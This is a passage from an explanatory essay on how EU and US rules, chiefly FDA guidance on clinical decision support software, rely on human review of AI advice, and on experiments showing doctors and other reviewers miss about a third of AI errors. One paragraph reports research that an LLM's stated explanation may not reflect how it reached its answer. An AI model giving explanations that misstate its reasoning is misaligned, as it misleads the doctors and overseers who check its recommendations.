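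The European Commission's proposed delay to the Act's high-risk rules is now law. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for the listed uses. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives August 2028 for high-risk AI in products covered by other EU safety laws.

In the US, a 2016 law exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the exemption has four conditions, one of which excludes software that analyses medical images. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out another condition, that professionals must be able to independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that the maker doesn't intend them to rely primarily on the software. This condition applies to the product and doesn't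 require doctors to carry out the review.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets these conditions in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 6 January and replaced on 29 January. CITI Program, which trains researchers, reports that the FDA recommends describing how the makers developed and tested the software, its known limits, and any missing or unusual data for the patient. The last item could be the most useful to a doctor because it concerns the patient she is treating.

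The FDA also warns of automation bias and generally won't exempt software for urgent decisions, because doctors would have no time to review its reasoning. That fits the experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which people with a 30-second deadline rarely overcame wrong advice. But Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), which discusses the 6 January version, points out that the FDA hasn't made clear which decisions count as urgent. Doctors who have only ten minutes per patient may lack time to review the software's reasoning even when there is no emergency.

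Reviewers may not be able to do what these rules expect. Awareness of automation bias is probably not enough, since training didn't protect the doctors in Qazi and colleagues' earlier trial. The power to overrule an AI isn't enough either, since most of the bail judges Angelova and colleagues studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it.

Reviewers do better when they have relevant information and time to use it. The radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they saw a plain answer or step-by-step reasoning. The fact-checkers declined to use about 64% of wrong verdicts, but also about a quarter of right ones. Reviewers in both groups stopped most of the mistakes but let through about a third, even under fairly favourable conditions. These experiments don't support regulators treating human review as a reliable barrier.

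Doctors may also be unable to review the basis for an LLM's recommendation. Spitzer and colleagues cite research showing that an LLM's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. Doctors can still check the recommendation, though not the LLM's reasoning, by comparing the explanation with the patient's records and scans. Before selling the software, its makers could test whether this check works by giving doctors a mix of sound and flawed recommendations.

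The FDA's guidance covers only software for professionals, as Covington notes, so it does not apply to the chatbot Frank uses at home. He is the only person who reviews the chatbot's advice unless he takes it to his surgeon.
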